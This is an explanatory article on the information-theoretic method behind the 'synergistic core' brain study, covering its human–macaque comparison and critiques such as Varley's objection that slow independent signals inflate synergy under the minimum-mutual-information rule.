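# The synergistic core of the human brain: what Luppi and colleagues measured, and its use in arguments about AI consciousness

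## How the method separates synergy from redundancy

The synergistic core of the human brain is a set of regions that rank relatively high in synergy. Synergy is information about the brain's next state that two regions carry together but neither carries alone. Most of these regions lie in the association cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that combines input from several senses and takes part in memory, planning and social thought. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues concluded that the brain's organisation makes sophisticated human thought possible by balancing two kinds of interaction. Redundant interactions make sensing and movement robust, because several regions hold the same information. Synergistic interactions combine different information and support complex thought, and human brains use them more than macaque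 brains do. These findings depend on a mathematical method for distinguishing synergy from redundancy in brain scans.

### The signals and the usual measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly by tracking oxygen in the blood, which changes over several seconds after nearby neurons become active. Luppi and colleagues used resting scans of 100 adults from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain images, with one image of the whole brain every 0.72 seconds. They divided each brain into 232 regions and averaged the signal within each region. This turned each person's scan into 232 series of numbers, which form 26,796 pairs. Before measuring synergy, they estimated the blood's delayed response and removed it from the signals.

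The usual way to compare two such series is functional connectivity, the correlation between the activity of two brain regions over time. Luppi and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of integration, since two regions with identical signals are perfectly correlated even though neither provides information that the other lacks.

Their alternative starts from mutual information, which in Claude Shannon's information theory is how much learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with correlation r, the mutual information is ½ log₂ [1/(1 − r²)]. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.21 bits, and a correlation of 0.9 gives about 1.20 bits.

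The same formula applies to a single region at two moments. Autocorrelation is the degree to which a signal's present value predicts its next one. Because the fMRI signal changes slowly, each region's present signal carries a good deal of information about its near future.

### Three kinds of information

Mutual information gives the total that two sources provide about a target, without distinguishing how they provide it. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting that total into parts, a framework known to its users as partial information decomposition (PID). Luppi and colleagues explain the parts with a person's two eyes:

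- **Unique information** comes from one source and not the other. Each eye sees a strip at the edge of the visual field that the other eye cannot see.
- **Redundancy** is information that each source carries on its own. Colour is largely redundant between the eyes, so a person who closes one eye still sees it.
- **Synergy** is information available only from both sources together. Stereoscopic depth disappears when either eye closes, because it comes from the comparison of two views.

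Two fair coins can illustrate the same distinction in exact numbers. Suppose the coins always land the same way, and the target is the side they show. Either coin alone gives 1 bit about the target, and both together still give only 1 bit, so that bit is redundant. Now suppose the coins are independent, and the target is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Each coin alone gives 0 bits, because seeing one still leaves even odds on the target. Seeing both determines the target, so together they give 1 bit, which is purely synergistic.

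Most real cases mix the kinds. For sources X and Y and a target Z, the PID equation is

I(X,Y; Z) = Red + Un(X) + Un(Y) + Syn

where I is mutual information and the four terms on the right are the redundancy, the unique information of each source, and the synergy. Shannon's theory supplies two more equations, because what one source provides alone must be either redundant or unique to it:

I(X; Z) = Red + Un(X)

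I(Y; Z) = Red + Un(Y)

That makes three equations for four unknowns. They fix only synergy minus redundancy, which equals I(X,Y; Z) − I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z). This difference is −1 for the identical coins and +1 for the XOR coins, but when both synergy and redundancy are present, it doesn't give the amount of each.

Two slightly larger coin systems show the gap. In the first, the target consists of two independent coins, and each source reveals a different one. In the second, both sources reveal the same coin, which is half of the target. Each source also holds a private coin, and the XOR of the two private coins is the other half. Intuitively, the first system has 2 bits of unique information, while the second has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Yet in both systems, each source alone provides 1 bit about the target and the two together provide 2. Shannon's three quantities are therefore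 identical, so separating the two cases requires an extra definition of what counts as "the same" information.

### Adding time

PID allows only one target, but a pair of brain regions has two future states, one for each region, and information can move between the regions. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extended PID to this case. The 2022 brain study uses this extension, abbreviated ΦID.

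The quantity that ΦID splits is the time-delayed mutual information (TDMI), which is how much the present state of a pair of signals reveals about the pair's state one time step later. For regions 1 and 2 it is

TDMI = I(X₁(t), X₂(t); X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1))

Ordinary PID could say whether this information was redundant, unique or synergistic before the time step, but not what form it took afterwards. ΦID classifies it at both ends. Four possibilities before and four after give a grid of 16 parts, which Mediano and colleagues sort into six types:

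| Before ↓ / After → | Redundant | Unique to region 1 | Unique to region 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Redundant** | storage | erasure | erasure | upward causation |
| **Unique to region 1** | copy | storage | transfer | upward causation |
| **Unique to region 2** | copy | transfer | storage | upward causation |
| **Synergistic** | downward causation | downward causation | downward causation | storage |

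The top left cell is persistent redundancy, and the bottom right cell is persistent synergy. When Luppi and colleagues report the "synergy" between two regions, they mean only the bottom right cell. In the table's causal names, "causation" means only that one thing helps to predict another, because the data come from recordings rather than experiments that intervene on the system.

Another coin system shows persistent synergy. Two fair coins land at random. At the next step they land at random again, except that they must match if they matched before and differ if they differed before. Knowing one or both past coins doesn't help predict either future coin on its own. The only information that carries over is whether the coins match, which is a property of the pair. This is 1 bit of persistent synergy.

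To get numbers for all 16 parts, ΦID sets up a system of linear equations. Nine of them come from Shannon mutual information:

- four between one region before and one region after;
- two between both regions before and one region after;
- two between one region before and both regions after;
- one between both regions before and both after, which is the TDMI itself.

Each of the nine is a sum of cells in the grid. For instance, the information that region 1 carries about its own next value is the sum of the four cells where the first two rows meet the first two columns.

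Six more equations come from ordinary PID redundancies. Three measure the redundant information that the two past signals provide about region 1's future, region 2's future, and the joint future. The other three run the same calculation backwards, from the two future signals to the past. That makes 15 equations for 16 unknowns, and a definition of persistent redundancy supplies the 16th equation. In the matching-coins example, eight of the nine mutual informations and all the redundancies are zero, so the one remaining bit must be in the bottom right cell.

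Whichever rule for redundancy is used, the TDMI includes all the information the past carries about the future only if the next state depends on the present state alone. Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of systems with many unobserved variables typically break this condition, and a brain scan is plausibly such a recording.

### The rule that closes the system

Luppi and colleagues chose the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smallest amount of information that any single source carries. For a single target this means

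Red(X,Y; Z) = the smaller of I(X; Z) and I(Y; Z)

The weaker source then has no unique information, and synergy is the information it adds once the stronger source is known. Across time, persistent redundancy is the minimum of I(Xᵢ(t); Xⱼ(t+1)) over every choice of i and j. A pair of regions has four such quantities: each region's information about its own next value and about the other region's next value.

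The choice of redundancy rule directly affects the synergy. If a different rule raised the persistent redundancy by 0.1 bits and left the other 15 equations unchanged, the persistent synergy would also rise by 0.1 bits.

An example from Williams and Beer shows how two redundancy rules can differ. A target takes the value 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. One source reveals whether the value is 2, and the other reveals whether it is 1. Each source provides 0.918 bits of information about the target, and together they provide 1.585 bits. Williams and Beer's rule compares how much information the sources provide about each outcome, then averages the smaller amounts. MMI compares only the sources' overall totals.

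| Rule | Redundancy | Unique information, each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.585 bits | 0.333 bits | 0.333 bits |
| MMI | 0.918 bits | 0 bits | 0.667 bits |

So the synergy doubles without any change in the data. Disagreement about the right rule began early. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy and proposes a geometric replacement. MMI also has critics.

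Luppi and colleagues give two reasons for using MMI. The first is that most proposed rules agree with it when the signals are Gaussian. Barrett (2014) proved this in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* for the broad class of rules in which redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target separately. The second is that linear-Gaussian models describe fMRI signals well and more complex models seem to add little. For this they cite work including *Is the brain macroscopically linear?* by Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2020).

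Barrett showed that linear signals can carry synergy. Take two uncorrelated Gaussian sources, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Each provides 0.21 bits about the target, and together they provide 0.50. Under MMI, 0.21 bits are redundant and 0.29 are synergistic. There is redundancy even though the sources are uncorrelated, because the correlation between sources has no effect on redundancy under MMI. Whichever rule one uses to define redundancy, the two sources together provide 0.085 bits more than the sum of their separate contributions. Barrett traced this surplus to the logarithm in Shannon's formula. It would vanish if one instead measured information as the reduction in the target's variance.

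Barrett's proof also requires the target to be a single variable. ΦID needs seven redundancies, and only four of them have one region at one moment as their target. Two have the joint state of both regions as their target, and persistent redundancy has two separate targets. The proof doesn't guarantee that other rules would agree with MMI on these three, and persistent synergy depends on all of them. The Gaussian argument for MMI is therefore reasonable but incomplete.

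Luppi and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by reducing every signal to two values, above or below its mean, and recomputing synergy and redundancy from the frequencies of those values. The main patterns across regions and networks remained. This is evidence that the results do not come from treating the data as Gaussian, but it does not test the MMI rule.

*Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the framework, compares rules more directly. Across 1,053 datasets from biology, physics, social systems and simulations, the researchers computed a summary measure with MMI and again with a rule called common change in surprisal, which compares information event by event. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.95. This is reassuring, but the summary measure adds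 several of the 16 parts together, so the result is weaker evidence about persistent synergy alone. Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a rule to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics. No rule suits every case, and some of the properties that researchers want from a rule are incompatible, so they recommend showing that a finding still holds under a different rule.

### The relation to integrated information theory

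The Φ in ΦID comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which ties consciousness to how much a system integrates information. IIT's proponents have proposed several measures of this integration, usually written Φ. One simple version, whole-minus-sum Φ, is the TDMI of the whole system minus the information that each part carries about its own future.

Mediano and colleagues used ΦID to show that this single number mixes different things. They compared three systems of two coins. In one, the second coin copies the first coin's previous value. In another, the first coin becomes the XOR of both coins' previous values. The third is the system in which only whether the coins match or differ persists. Whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 bit for all three, but ΦID assigns that bit to a different cell each time: transfer for the copying system, downward causation for the XOR system, and persistent synergy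 for the matching system.

The decomposition also explains why whole-minus-sum Φ can be negative, which makes little sense for an amount of integration. Each region's information about its own future includes the persistent redundancy, so subtracting that information for both regions removes the redundancy twice. In a highly redundant system, the extra subtraction outweighs the other terms and makes Φ negative. Mediano and colleagues add the persistent redundancy back once to get a revised measure, ΦR, which they use as the summary measure in their comparison of rules. In a simulation of two linked signals with increasingly correlated noise, whole-minus-sum Φ fell below zero while ΦR stayed positive.

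ΦID is therefore a tool for decomposing such measures, and using it does not commit anyone to IIT's account of consciousness. Persistent synergy is also distinct from Φ. It contributes to whole-minus-sum Φ and to ΦR, but Mediano and colleagues also examined geometric integrated information and causal density, which are both zero for the matching coins even though persistent synergy is the only kind of information in that example.

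## What the brain data showed

Luppi and colleagues used one 15-minute resting scan from each of the 100 people to calculate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of brain regions. They then asked which regions rank high on each measure, whether macaque brains show the same pattern, and which biological features vary with it.

### From scans to a gradient

To get one score per region, Luppi and colleagues averaged the pairwise values across people, then added up each region's synergy with the other 231 regions and did the same for redundancy. They ranked the regions from 1 (lowest) to 232 (highest) on each total and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A region ranked 200 for synergy and 50 for redundancy would score +150. These scores form the redundancy-to-synergy gradient, and the regions at its positive end make up the "synergistic core".

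The gradient is based on how each region ranks for synergy and for redundancy relative to other regions. A "redundant" region ranks higher for redundancy than for synergy, but it can still have more synergy than redundancy. Average synergy was 2.41 per connection within the brain's standard functional networks and 2.47 between them, while average redundancy was 0.087 within networks and 0.026 between them. Even within networks, synergy was about 28 times larger. The core has no sharp boundary, because the scores form a continuum and a score of zero means only that a region's two ranks are equal.

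Ranking also hides how little synergy varies. Its standard deviation across connections is only 2% to 4% of its mean, whereas redundancy's is about as large as its mean. Regions are ranked from 1 to 232 on both measures, so a slight difference in synergy can move a region as many ranks as a severalfold difference in redundancy.

The redundant end contains the somatomotor network (touch and movement), the salience network (which responds to important events) and most visual regions. The synergistic end contains three networks:

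- the default mode network, which is active during rest, remembering and thinking about other people;
- the fronto-parietal network, which helps to control attention and working memory;
- the "limbic" network, which here means the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes and the tips of the temporal lobes.

Luppi and colleagues connected this anatomy to mental functions using NeuroSynth, an automated tool that pools thousands of published fMRI studies and links topics to brain areas. They cut the gradient into 20 slices and compared each slice with 24 topics. Regions at the redundant end matched hearing, vision and motion most strongly, and regions at the synergistic end matched social cognition, memory and cognitive control. This evidence is indirect because the 100 people were resting, and the link to cognition comes from studies of other people.

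Across pairs of brain regions, redundancy had an average correlation of 0.62 with functional connectivity, while synergy had one of −0.29. Pairs with similar signals thus tend to have high redundancy and somewhat lower synergy. This supports Luppi and colleagues' warning against reading functional connectivity as a measure of integration.

### Networks and wiring

Luppi and colleagues also treated the pairwise values as two networks, one of synergy and one of redundancy, with regions as nodes and larger values as stronger links. They compared the networks' global efficiency, which is high when strong links give short paths between all nodes. Global efficiency was 2.47 for synergy and 0.07 for redundancy. They took this as a sign that synergy suits communication across the whole brain.

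The synergistic network's global efficiency adds little to what its average link strength already shows. When all links have nearly the same strength, the shortest path between two nodes is the direct link, so global efficiency is the average link strength. Average synergy per connection was about 2.46, almost exactly the reported efficiency. Luppi and colleagues also attribute the result to the high strength of the synergistic links.

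Modularity, which measures how well a network splits into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them, is more informative. It was 0.29 for redundancy and 0.003 for synergy, so redundancy clusters into groups while synergy is spread almost evenly. This is consistent with the averages given earlier, since redundancy is more than three times as strong within functional networks as between them, while synergy is only about 2.5% stronger between them.

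Finally, Luppi and colleagues compared synergy and redundancy with white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that connect distant regions. They traced these bundles with diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water through tissue. The number of traced fibres between two regions had a correlation of 0.16 with redundancy and −0.008 with synergy. Redundancy averaged 0.074 between directly connected regions and 0.029 between regions without a direct connection. Synergy averaged 2.43 and 2.46 respectively, a difference of about 1%.

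Luppi and colleagues concluded that direct connections keep information robust, while indirect routes give different streams of information more chance to combine. The data support the first claim, about redundancy, better than the second, about synergy. Almost all these differences have p-values below 0.001, but p-values are a poor measure of importance. The tests within and between networks used 53,592 connections, exactly twice the number of pairs of brain regions, so each pair was counted twice.

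### Humans and macaques

To compare species, Luppi and colleagues used 19 resting scans from 10 awake macaques. They divided the synergy and redundancy of each pair of brain regions by the pair's TDMI, the total information that ΦID splits into parts, and averaged the results across the brain.

| Share of TDMI | Humans | Macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent synergy | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| Persistent redundancy | 1.2% | 1.1% |
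| The other 14 parts | 5.1% | 8.8% |

The bottom row is what remains after subtracting the other two. The species differ in synergy by 3.6 percentage points, a large gap compared with the variation within each species (a standard deviation of less than one point). The difference in redundancy was not statistically significant. The test treated the 19 scans as independent, although nine of the animals had been scanned twice.

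The harder question is whether the gap reflects the brains or the recordings. The human scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds and the macaque scanner every 2.6 seconds. The researchers had also filtered the two sets of signals differently, and overall functional connectivity differed between the species. They ran a control for each of these differences:

- **Scan interval.** They built a computer model of the human brain, fitted it to the human scans, and simulated scans with an interval of 2.6 seconds. The synergy share was still higher than in the macaques. However, the redundancy share was now higher too (p = 0.036), so the simulation did not fully reproduce the original result.
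- **Filtering.** They applied the same frequency filter to both species. Synergy remained higher in humans, and redundancy remained equal.
- **Overall connectivity.** They compared the macaques with only the 28 people whose total functional connectivity fell within the macaque range. Synergy was still higher in humans.

These controls make it unlikely that filtering or overall connectivity explains the gap. The control for scan interval is weaker because it relies on simulated brains. The same point could be tested with real data by keeping only every third or fourth human image, which would give intervals of 2.16 or 2.88 seconds. Other differences remain, including the scanners and the species' blood responses. A share of TDMI can also change because total TDMI changes.

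The macaque gradient broadly resembled the human one, with sensory and motor regions at the redundant end. The main exception was the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which lies towards the synergistic end in humans and the redundant end in macaques. The paper describes redundancy as "more prevalent than synergy" in the macaque prefrontal cortex, but the gradient only ranks regions relative to one another. Synergy makes up about 90% of the total across the macaque brain.

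*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) treats the comparison as settled, stating as background that synergistic interactions are "selectively expanded in humans". Comparing only humans and macaques cannot establish this, because synergy might have increased in the human lineage, increased earlier in an ancestor shared with other apes, or decreased in the macaque lineage. Scans of chimpanzees or other apes would help distinguish these possibilities.

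### Genes, synapses and receptors

Luppi and colleagues did use chimpanzee data, but only on the size of cortical regions. They compared the human gradient with a map of how much each region has expanded in humans relative to chimpanzees, and with several other biological maps:

- **Human-accelerated brain genes** are active mainly in the brain and lie in stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in humans.
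- **Aerobic glycolysis** is the use of glucose beyond what a region's oxygen consumption predicts. Earlier research links it to the growth of synapses, the junctions between neurons.
- **Receptor diversity** is how varied a region's receptors for chemical signals are, across 15 types.
- **Synaptic density** comes from positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer that binds to synapses. The researchers reduced these scans to two main spatial patterns.

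Neighbouring brain regions tend to be similar, so two brain maps can correlate by chance. Researchers allow for this with a "spin test", in which they rotate one map around the brain's surface thousands of times at random and count how often it matches the other map as well as it did before rotation.

| Map | Regions | Correlation with gradient | Spin-test p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion since chimpanzees | 57 | 0.40 | 0.010 |
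| Human-accelerated brain genes | 57 | 0.48 | 0.002 |
| Aerobic glycolysis | 78 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Receptor diversity | 39 | 0.54 | not reported |
| Synaptic density, pattern 1 | 68 | 0.22 | 0.053 |
| Synaptic density, pattern 2 | 68 | 0.28 | 0.059 |

The strongest correlation, for receptor diversity, has no spin test, because the test needs data from the whole cortex. Neither synaptic pattern has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Luppi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that synaptic density "predicts regional prevalence of synergy". They did not correct these p-values for the number of maps they tried, but the three lowest would remain significant after a standard correction (Holm's method) across the five spin tests.

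Separate genetic evidence supports a link with synapses. Luppi and colleagues searched more than 20,000 genes for patterns of activity that follow the gradient, and the two best patterns explained 30% of its variation. Genes involved in synapses and in learning and memory were over-represented in these patterns.

Regions with high gradient scores also tend to have certain other properties, but these correlations cannot show that any of those properties produces synergy. The maps also come from different people. The brain scans are from adults with an average age of 29, the synaptic maps from 15 volunteers averaging 68, and the receptor data from three deceased donors averaging 75. Association cortex also differs from sensory cortex in many ways, so any measure that separates the two will tend to match many of these maps.

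A region's total ordinary functional connectivity correlates with receptor diversity (−0.52) and human-accelerated brain genes (−0.38) nearly as strongly as the gradient does, but in the opposite direction. Its correlations with cortical expansion (−0.18) and aerobic glycolysis (−0.11) are much weaker than the gradient's, so the gradient does capture something that functional connectivity doesn't.

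In a blog post on the preprint, *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*, Neuroskeptic (2020) called the work impressive but the comparisons with other maps "basically commentary" on the synergy map itself. That is fair, because the comparisons make the gradient more interesting if synergy means what the researchers think it means, but they do not test whether it does.

Luppi and colleagues worded their claims more cautiously in the journal than in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they called synergistic interactions "the fundamental drivers of complex human cognition" and wrote that human-accelerated genes "promote" them. In the published abstract, synergistic interactions "support" complex cognition, and receptor diversity and human-accelerated genes support synergy. Even "support" suggests a causal role that correlations cannot establish. Imperial College London's headline,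 *Study reveals how human brains have evolved to be smarter*, is stronger still, although the study compared resting scans and did not measure intelligence in either species.

### Shared inputs, larger groups and tasks

Neuroskeptic also questioned what synergy between two regions means. It could indicate that the regions interact, but it could also arise if neither sends any signals and both receive input from other regions that do interact.

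A later study contains an example of synergy without interaction. Li, Xu and Calhoun (2025), in *Functional Correspondences in the Human and Marmoset Visual Cortex During Movie Watching*, applied ΦID to scans of about 25 visual areas in 13 people and 8 marmosets (small monkeys) watching the same films. Within each species, redundancy was stronger among early and middle visual areas than among higher ones, and some of the strongest synergy involved areas that respond to faces.

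Li and colleagues then paired human areas with marmoset areas. Pairs with higher ordinary correlation tended to have more redundancy (correlation coefficient 0.81) and less synergy (−0.42), much like pairs within human brains. They interpret high synergy between a human area and a marmoset area as a sign of similar function. But the humans and marmosets were in separate scanners and shared only the film, so synergy between their areas cannot be evidence that the areas interact. The study also did not compare the total amount of synergy in the two species, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the macaque result.

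Neuroskeptic suggested analysing more than two regions at a time as one remedy. *Gradients of O-information highlight synergy and redundancy in physiological applications* does this with O-information, a measure of whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a group of signals. It reports that the default mode network is the least redundant and that the somatosensory network, which handles touch, is strongly redundant. The broad ordering of regions therefore does not depend on ΦID alone.

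That ordering may not apply to every kind of information. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* describes electrode recordings from the brain surface of five awake marmosets listening to sequences of sounds. Signals about unexpected sounds were synergistic even within the auditory cortex, a sensory region. These signals carried synergy about an event in the outside world, whereas Luppi and colleagues measured synergy about the brain's own next state. The two results are compatible, but they show that sensory processing is not always redundant.

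Neuroskeptic also asked whether doing a complex task increases synergy. In *Estimating measures of information processing during cognitive tasks*, Gohil, Cliff and colleagues (2026) examined scans of 470 people during a memory task. In the harder version, participants said whether each item matched the one shown two items earlier. The easier version required attention but little memory.

The researchers measured how the past states of two brain regions jointly predict the next state of one of them. They used net synergy, which is synergy minus redundancy, because direct measures of each are disputed. Compared with the easier version of the task, the harder version shifted interactions towards redundancy in most of the cortex, but towards synergy in part of the fronto-parietal control network. People who performed better showed a stronger shift towards redundancy.

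Net synergy can fall because redundancy rises, so these results do not show that synergy itself decreased. They are still evidence against the idea that harder thinking makes the whole brain more synergistic. The exception, the fronto-parietal network, fits Luppi and colleagues' account better because it is part of their synergistic core.

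## Does the measure detect integration, or slow independent signals?

Luppi and colleagues interpret synergy as integration, calling it "a rigorous quantification of how brain regions mutually influence each other's activity". Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, argued that the MMI rule undermines this interpretation, because under MMI two independent signals can have high synergy.

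### Varley's two systems

Varley compared two systems, each with two variables that take the value 0 or 1. In the first, each variable alternates between 0 and 1, whatever the other does. Each variable's present value determines its next one, so each carries 1 bit about its own future and the TDMI is 2 bits. The second is the matching-coins system, in which the only thing that persists is whether the two variables match. Its TDMI is 1 bit, which only the two variables together carry.

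Whole-minus-sum Φ is 0 bits for the oscillators and 1 bit for the matching pair, but under MMI both systems have zero redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Varley defines synergy as the information the pair carries about its joint future beyond what its more informative member carries alone. For the oscillators, that is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The second oscillator's information about itself counts as synergy because the first oscillator doesn't have it.

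Varley then took 1,000 pairs of brain regions from one person in the Human Connectome Project. He shifted the signals in each pair relative to each other in time, moving the part that ran off the end back to the start. This keeps each signal's autocorrelation but destroys any real relationship between the two. He averaged the results over 100 random shifts per pair.

Whole-minus-sum Φ almost always fell to zero, as it should, but synergy rose in many pairs. The change in synergy had a correlation of 0.97 with the mutual information between the two original signals, so the pairs that had been most alike gained the most. Identical signals show why this can happen. The second adds nothing to the first, so synergy is zero. Once a shift makes them different, everything the second signal predicts about itself is new and counts as synergy.

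Varley's general formula for this change appears to contain an error. It gives a negative number for two signals that are already independent, although separating them should change nothing. The toy systems and the measurements do not depend on the formula. He concluded that MMI "should probably not continue to be used in its current form".

### The same case in ΦID

The brain study measured persistent synergy, which differs slightly from Varley's synergy. The calculation below applies the ΦID equations to independent signals.

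Let two independent signals carry c₁ and c₂ about their own next values, with c₁ no larger than c₂. The TDMI is c₁ + c₂. Neither signal predicts the other, so persistent redundancy is zero. The trouble comes from the redundancy about the pair's joint future. Signal 1 carries c₁ about that future and signal 2 carries c₂. MMI counts the smaller amount, c₁, as redundant, although the two signals carry information about different things. Barrett's proof does not cover this case. Solving the system gives:

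| Before ↓ / After → | Redundant | Unique to 1 | Unique to 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Redundant** | 0 | 0 | 0 | c₁ |
| **Unique to 1** | 0 | c₁ | 0 | −c₁ |
| **Unique to 2** | 0 | 0 | c₂ | −c₁ |
| **Synergistic** | c₁ | −c₁ | −c₁ | 2c₁ |

Persistent synergy is 2c₁. The 16 parts add up to the correct total only because four of them are negative. Varley's synergy is half the persistent synergy. It is the sum of the whole bottom row, which covers every form the information can take afterwards: c₁ − c₁ − c₁ + 2c₁ = c₁. By the measure in the brain study, Varley's oscillators have 2 bits of synergy, twice as much as the matching pair.

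For Gaussian signals with autocorrelation a, c = −½ ln(1 − a²) in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If both signals have an autocorrelation of 0.96, c is about 1.27 nats, and the entire TDMI of 2.55 nats counts as persistent synergy. An autocorrelation this high is realistic because Luppi and colleagues kept only fluctuations between 0.008 and 0.09 cycles per second, and a signal with equal power across that range has an autocorrelation of about 0.97 between images 0.72 seconds apart.

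Real brain signals are correlated, so a closer model gives the two signals partly shared random input while neither influences the other. Each signal's next value is a times its present value plus the new input. If the inputs have correlation ρ, the same equations give

persistent redundancy = d = −½ ln(1 − a²ρ²)

persistent synergy = 2c − d

With a = 0.96 and ρ = 0.3, redundancy is 0.04 nats and synergy is 2.50 nats. The model also predicts that synergy and redundancy always add up to 2c, so that synergy is lower wherever redundancy is higher. The averages in the brain study come very close to this:

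| Pairs of regions | Redundancy | Synergy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a functional network | 0.087 | 2.41 | 2.50 |
| Between functional networks | 0.026 | 2.47 | 2.50 |
| Directly connected | 0.074 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| Not directly connected | 0.029 | 2.46 | 2.49 |

The paper gives no unit for these figures, but the constant sum does not depend on the unit. The slightly higher synergy between networks may therefore simply reflect their lower redundancy. The model could also explain why synergy hardly varies across the brain, since the same filter gives every region a similar autocorrelation.

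Brain regions do influence each other, and these results are consistent with that, because weak influences would barely change the averages. But the averages would look much the same without any influence, so they are poor evidence of integration.

### What the surrogate tests protect

Two years before Varley's note, Luppi and colleagues had tested whether artificial data could reproduce the gradient's correlations with other brain maps. They made three kinds of surrogate gradient:

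- **Phase-randomised signals.** They split each region's signal into waves of different frequencies, kept the strength of each wave, randomised its timing and added the waves back together. This preserves autocorrelation but removes the correlation between regions.
- **Shuffled synergy.** They shuffled the synergy values among pairs of regions and kept the real redundancy ranks.
- **Random opposite map.** They replaced the synergy ranks with random numbers that had the same negative correlation with the real redundancy ranks.

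| Map | Real gradient | Phase-randomised | Shuffled synergy | Random opposite map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion since chimpanzees | 0.40* | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| Human-accelerated brain genes | 0.48* | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Aerobic glycolysis | 0.40* | 0.26* | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Receptor diversity | 0.54* | −0.16 | 0.19 | 0.54* |
| Synaptic density, pattern 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Synaptic density, pattern 2 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.32* | 0.24* |

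An asterisk marks p < 0.05, from a spin test for every map except receptor diversity.

The links with cortical expansion and human-accelerated genes hold up best, since no surrogate produces links nearly as strong. The other links are less specific. Independent signals still show part of the link with glycolysis. A random map that runs opposite to redundancy matches receptor diversity as well as the real gradient does. Shuffled synergy matches the second synaptic pattern slightly better than real synergy does.

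Even for expansion and genes, the tests omit one comparison. The gradient is the difference between each region's synergy and redundancy rankings, and phase randomisation disrupts both. Without correlations between regions, redundancy is close to zero everywhere, so its ranking is mostly noise. The other two surrogates keep the real redundancy ranking but pair it with random synergy. None of the three surrogates combines the real redundancy ranking with synergy that comes only from autocorrelation. That combination would test Varley's objection, and the data for it already exist.

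### Comparing humans with macaques

The surrogate tests concern the ranking of regions, so they do not rule out that slow independent signals produce the absolute amount of synergy or the gap between species. For independent signals, synergy's share of the TDMI is 2c₁/(c₁ + c₂), which depends only on the ratio of c₁ to c₂. It equals the human figure of 93.7% when c₁ is 88% of c₂, and the macaque figure of 90.1% when c₁ is 82% of c₂. Slightly more varied autocorrelations among macaque regions could therefore produce the whole gap, even if no region in either species influenced any other. Repeating the species comparison with phase-randomised signals would show whether they do.

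Dividing by total information can also mislead because it removes the effect of the total only if every kind of information grows in proportion to it, and not every kind does. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) explains this problem. Rosas, Bor and Mediano worked on both that paper and the 2022 brain study.

In their example, the target is the average of two correlated Gaussian sources, plus noise. Increasing the noise weakens the signal without changing how the sources combine. But when the noise variance rises from 1 to 100, synergy's share under MMI falls from 56% to 26%, and the system switches from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. Synergy's share also depends on total information in random Gaussian systems. Most of those with a total of 1 nat are dominated by unique information, while those with 3 nats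 are dominated by synergy. So two brains or two scanners with different totals can have different synergy shares for reasons unrelated to how the brains combine information.

Liardi and colleagues proposed a correction called NuMIT (Null Models for Information Theory):

1. Calculate the total information and its parts for the real system.
2. Generate a random system and adjust its noise until its total matches the real one.
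3. Calculate the parts of the random system, and repeat for many random systems.
4. Report where the real system's synergy falls among the random ones, as a percentile.

They tried NuMIT on recordings of brain activity under LSD, ketamine and psilocybin. Raw synergy fell under all three drugs because total information fell. Synergy's share of the total did not change consistently. With NuMIT, synergy rose under all three, meaning it was higher than expected for the reduced total.

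The 2022 species comparison used the simple division that NuMIT is meant to replace. NuMIT was designed for PID, and its creators name ΦID as a future extension. *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality* describes a related use with time-delayed information, in which simulated pairs of neurons have the same TDMI as the recorded ones. Matching total information would still not answer Varley's objection, because the random systems may not have the same autocorrelation as the brain signals. A fair comparison of species would have to match both total information and autocorrelation.

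### Other rules for redundancy

Varley objects to MMI rather than to the idea of synergy, so a different rule might avoid the problem. He points to a rule based on "shared exclusions", which compares the possibilities that each source rules out. This rule distinguishes the oscillators from the matching pair, but it can produce negative values for redundancy and synergy.

There is no agreed replacement for MMI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Rosas co-wrote, describes MMI as an upper bound on redundancy. For a single target, synergy minus redundancy is fixed, so MMI gives the highest synergy that any such rule allows. Under the paper's reporting guidelines, researchers should rule out autocorrelation as the source of synergy, compare their estimates with suitable shuffled data, and try a second rule that could give a different result. The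 2022 study partly met the first two guidelines with its phase-randomised signals, but it used only MMI.

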